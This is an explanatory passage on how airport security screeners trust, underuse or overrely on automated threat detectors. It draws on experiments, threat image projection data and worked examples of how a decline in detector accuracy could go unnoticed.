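People often underestimate an aid's accuracy. In one experiment in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, people estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated scans, with advice that was right either 90% or 100% of the time. On average, they thought the advice had been right about 77% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people may make such underestimates because they expect automation to be perfect and so give each error a lot of weight.

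Underreliance can seem reasonable to a screener who underestimates her aid's accuracy. Suppose she is right on 80% of bags and believes that her aid, which is right on 95%, is right on only 77%. She will conclude that she is the better judge and ignore it, which makes her accuracy 15 percentage points lower than if she had followed it. Telling her the true figure should help, but probably not enough. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants knew how accurate their system was and still followed it too rarely.

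### Explaining a detector to professional screeners

The most direct test with working screeners concerns the AI detectors now entering airports. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) randomly assigned 33 screeners to receive either basic or detailed information about such a detector. They then tested the screeners' knowledge and asked them to explain X-ray images on which the detector had made correct and incorrect suggestions, to try to reveal each screener's mental model, or idea of how the detector reaches its results.

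Screeners given the detailed information scored higher on the knowledge test, but they did not explain the detector's suggestions any better or report more trust in it. With 16 or 17 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It did detect the gain in knowledge, however, so any effect of the information on the screeners' explanations was probably smaller.

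Detailed information may also raise trust in the detector among screeners who enjoy dealing with technology and lower it among others, a difference that would not show in the average. Staufer and colleagues suggest this, but their evidence is only a correlation. Among the roughly 16 screeners given detailed information, those who enjoy dealing with technology trusted the detector more. Such a split would be a poor result for a training course, since the detector is equally accurate whoever uses it.

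Information has seemed more useful in some experiments with other participants. *AI-assisted airport luggage screening*, an online summary by sachiniw, describes one by Madhavan (2014) in which people searched luggage images for knives. Some of them learned how the aid had been developed, what it did, and that its credibility was not yet established. They then trusted and used it better than people who had received no information. Unlike Staufer's screeners, who had only the information, all the participants also learned after each image whether they had been right, so they could test what they had read against experience.

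People can trust an aid more after an explanation without having absorbed what the explanation said. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew an aid's false alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not, yet trust was no higher when the rate was low than when it was high. The two aids were equally reliable, so equal trust was defensible, but a screener should treat their alarms very differently.

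Staufer and colleagues recommend discussing examples of the detector's decisions with screeners, or letting them practise with it on a computer or on the job. They say that such practice has shown promising first results with other AI systems. This makes sense, because a screener may remember that a detector confuses metal bag supports with knives and still not recognise a support in an image. She can practise recognising them by judging a hundred images, seeing what the detector marked and then learning what was in each bag.

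However, feedback does not reliably correct people's trust. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, repeated the colour task with 80 new participants and gave them the right answer after every trial. Their trust still did not rise or fall with the aid's accuracy. Liechty's participants, who also had feedback, apparently did learn to disregard most of the advice of a 60% accurate aid, but the researcher had told them it was poor and its accuracy stayed the same. Neither experiment tests the best argument for practice, which is that people might learn the kinds of image on which a real detector tends to fail. The errors of a simulated aid usually follow no pattern that a person could learn.

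### Feedback at a checkpoint

A screener gets little feedback at work, and she learns more about the aid's alarms than about its misses. If officers search a flagged bag and tell her what they found, she learns whether the alarm was correct, but she doesn't find out when she and the aid both pass a bag with a knife in it.

This makes a good aid look bad. The aid in the earlier example had a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. At an airport where one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, screeners would see that 98 out of 100 alarms were false, and they would have hardly any chance to notice how accurate its all-clears were.

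Threat image projection supplies some of the missing feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that these systems typically insert a stored image of a weapon into 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected item, the system shows her at once whether it was projected. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, officers search the bag. The target rate was 2.9% at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied. If one bag in 1,000 there contained a real weapon, projection would raise the share of images with a weapon to about one in 33.

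The data cover four years, 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats. With roughly 100 projected threats per screener, 70% of the variation in hit rates between screeners reflected real differences rather than luck, provided that the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. At the airport's rate of projection, a screener sees 100 projected threats in about 3,400 bags. If a screener's job depended on her hit rate, her employer should want 80% or 90% of the variation to reflect real differences. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies that this would take about 170 or 390 projected threats, respectively.

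A screener's results with projected threats also predicted whether she would catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. That is reassuring, because some of the projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners judged 65% of images to be flawed or implausible when a weapon was projected among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was projected into a bag. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will get encouraging feedback without getting better at finding weapons.

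This feedback covers only the screener's own accuracy, and she also needs to know the aid's. The machines in Buser's study had no automated explosives detection, so the results don't show how projection works alongside an aid. If the system inserted the weapon before the detector analysed the image, the airport could record how the screener and the aid each did on the same bags. If it inserted the weapon afterwards, the detector would have analysed a harmless bag and raised no alarm, and the screener would learn from every projected weapon not to trust the detector's all-clears.

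### Noticing that a trusted aid has become worse

An update or a new kind of bag or knife could make a detector less accurate. Holland and Neyedli's 2025 experiment offers evidence on whether people would notice. Participants who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with a poor one, even as its accuracy fell to chance. Their own accuracy also rose and fell more closely with the aid's, which suggests that they kept following it. The researchers call this complacency, but they did not measure reliance directly. The earlier version of the experiment did, and found that people reduced their reliance a little.

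A small adjustment to the aid's accuracy would not be enough. In that earlier version, reliance fell by about three percentage points for every ten-point drop in the aid's accuracy. Suppose a screener follows a 95% accurate aid on 90% of bags, perhaps because she kept a habit of complying that she formed under time pressure. If the aid's accuracy fell to 60% and she adjusted at that rate, she would still follow it on about 80% of bags. She would be right on 64% of bags, compared with 62% if she had not adjusted and 80% if she had ignored the aid.

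*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) reports that people who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive than sceptics to changes in an aid's reliability, both up and down. In the experiment, 225 people searched 200 luggage images with an aid whose reliability varied. Pop (2013), in a thesis of the same name with 176 participants, attributes the difference to how people explained the aid's errors, as the more sensitive people blamed the situation rather than the aid. In the 2014 article, the difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants believed caused the errors. Telling screeners which conditions make a detector fail may therefore help. But the results concern people's ratings of the aid, which can differ from how they use its advice.

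All these participants saw plenty of targets. At an airport, whether a screener could notice a change depends on which errors become more common. The table shows what would happen to the aid described above over 100,000 bags, 100 of them with a weapon:

| | Before the change | Hit rate falls to 60% | False alarm rate rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 5,090 | 5,055 | 10,085 |
| Weapons the aid clears | 5 | 40 | 5 |
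| Reliability | 95% | 95% | 90% |

If the false alarm rate doubled, screeners would see twice as many alarms and would complain within days. If the aid began to miss eight times as many weapons, the number of alarms would fall by less than 1%, and the aid's reliability would stay at 95%. Screeners who inspected every image might find some of the additional missed weapons, but each screener would see only a few, and those who viewed only the images that set off an alarm would see none.

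Projected weapons could reveal the change if the detector analysed them too, because it would miss about 40 out of 100 instead of five. But stored images can only reveal weaknesses in detecting the weapons they show. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so a new type of knife could be missing from both the images used to test the detector and those used to train it.
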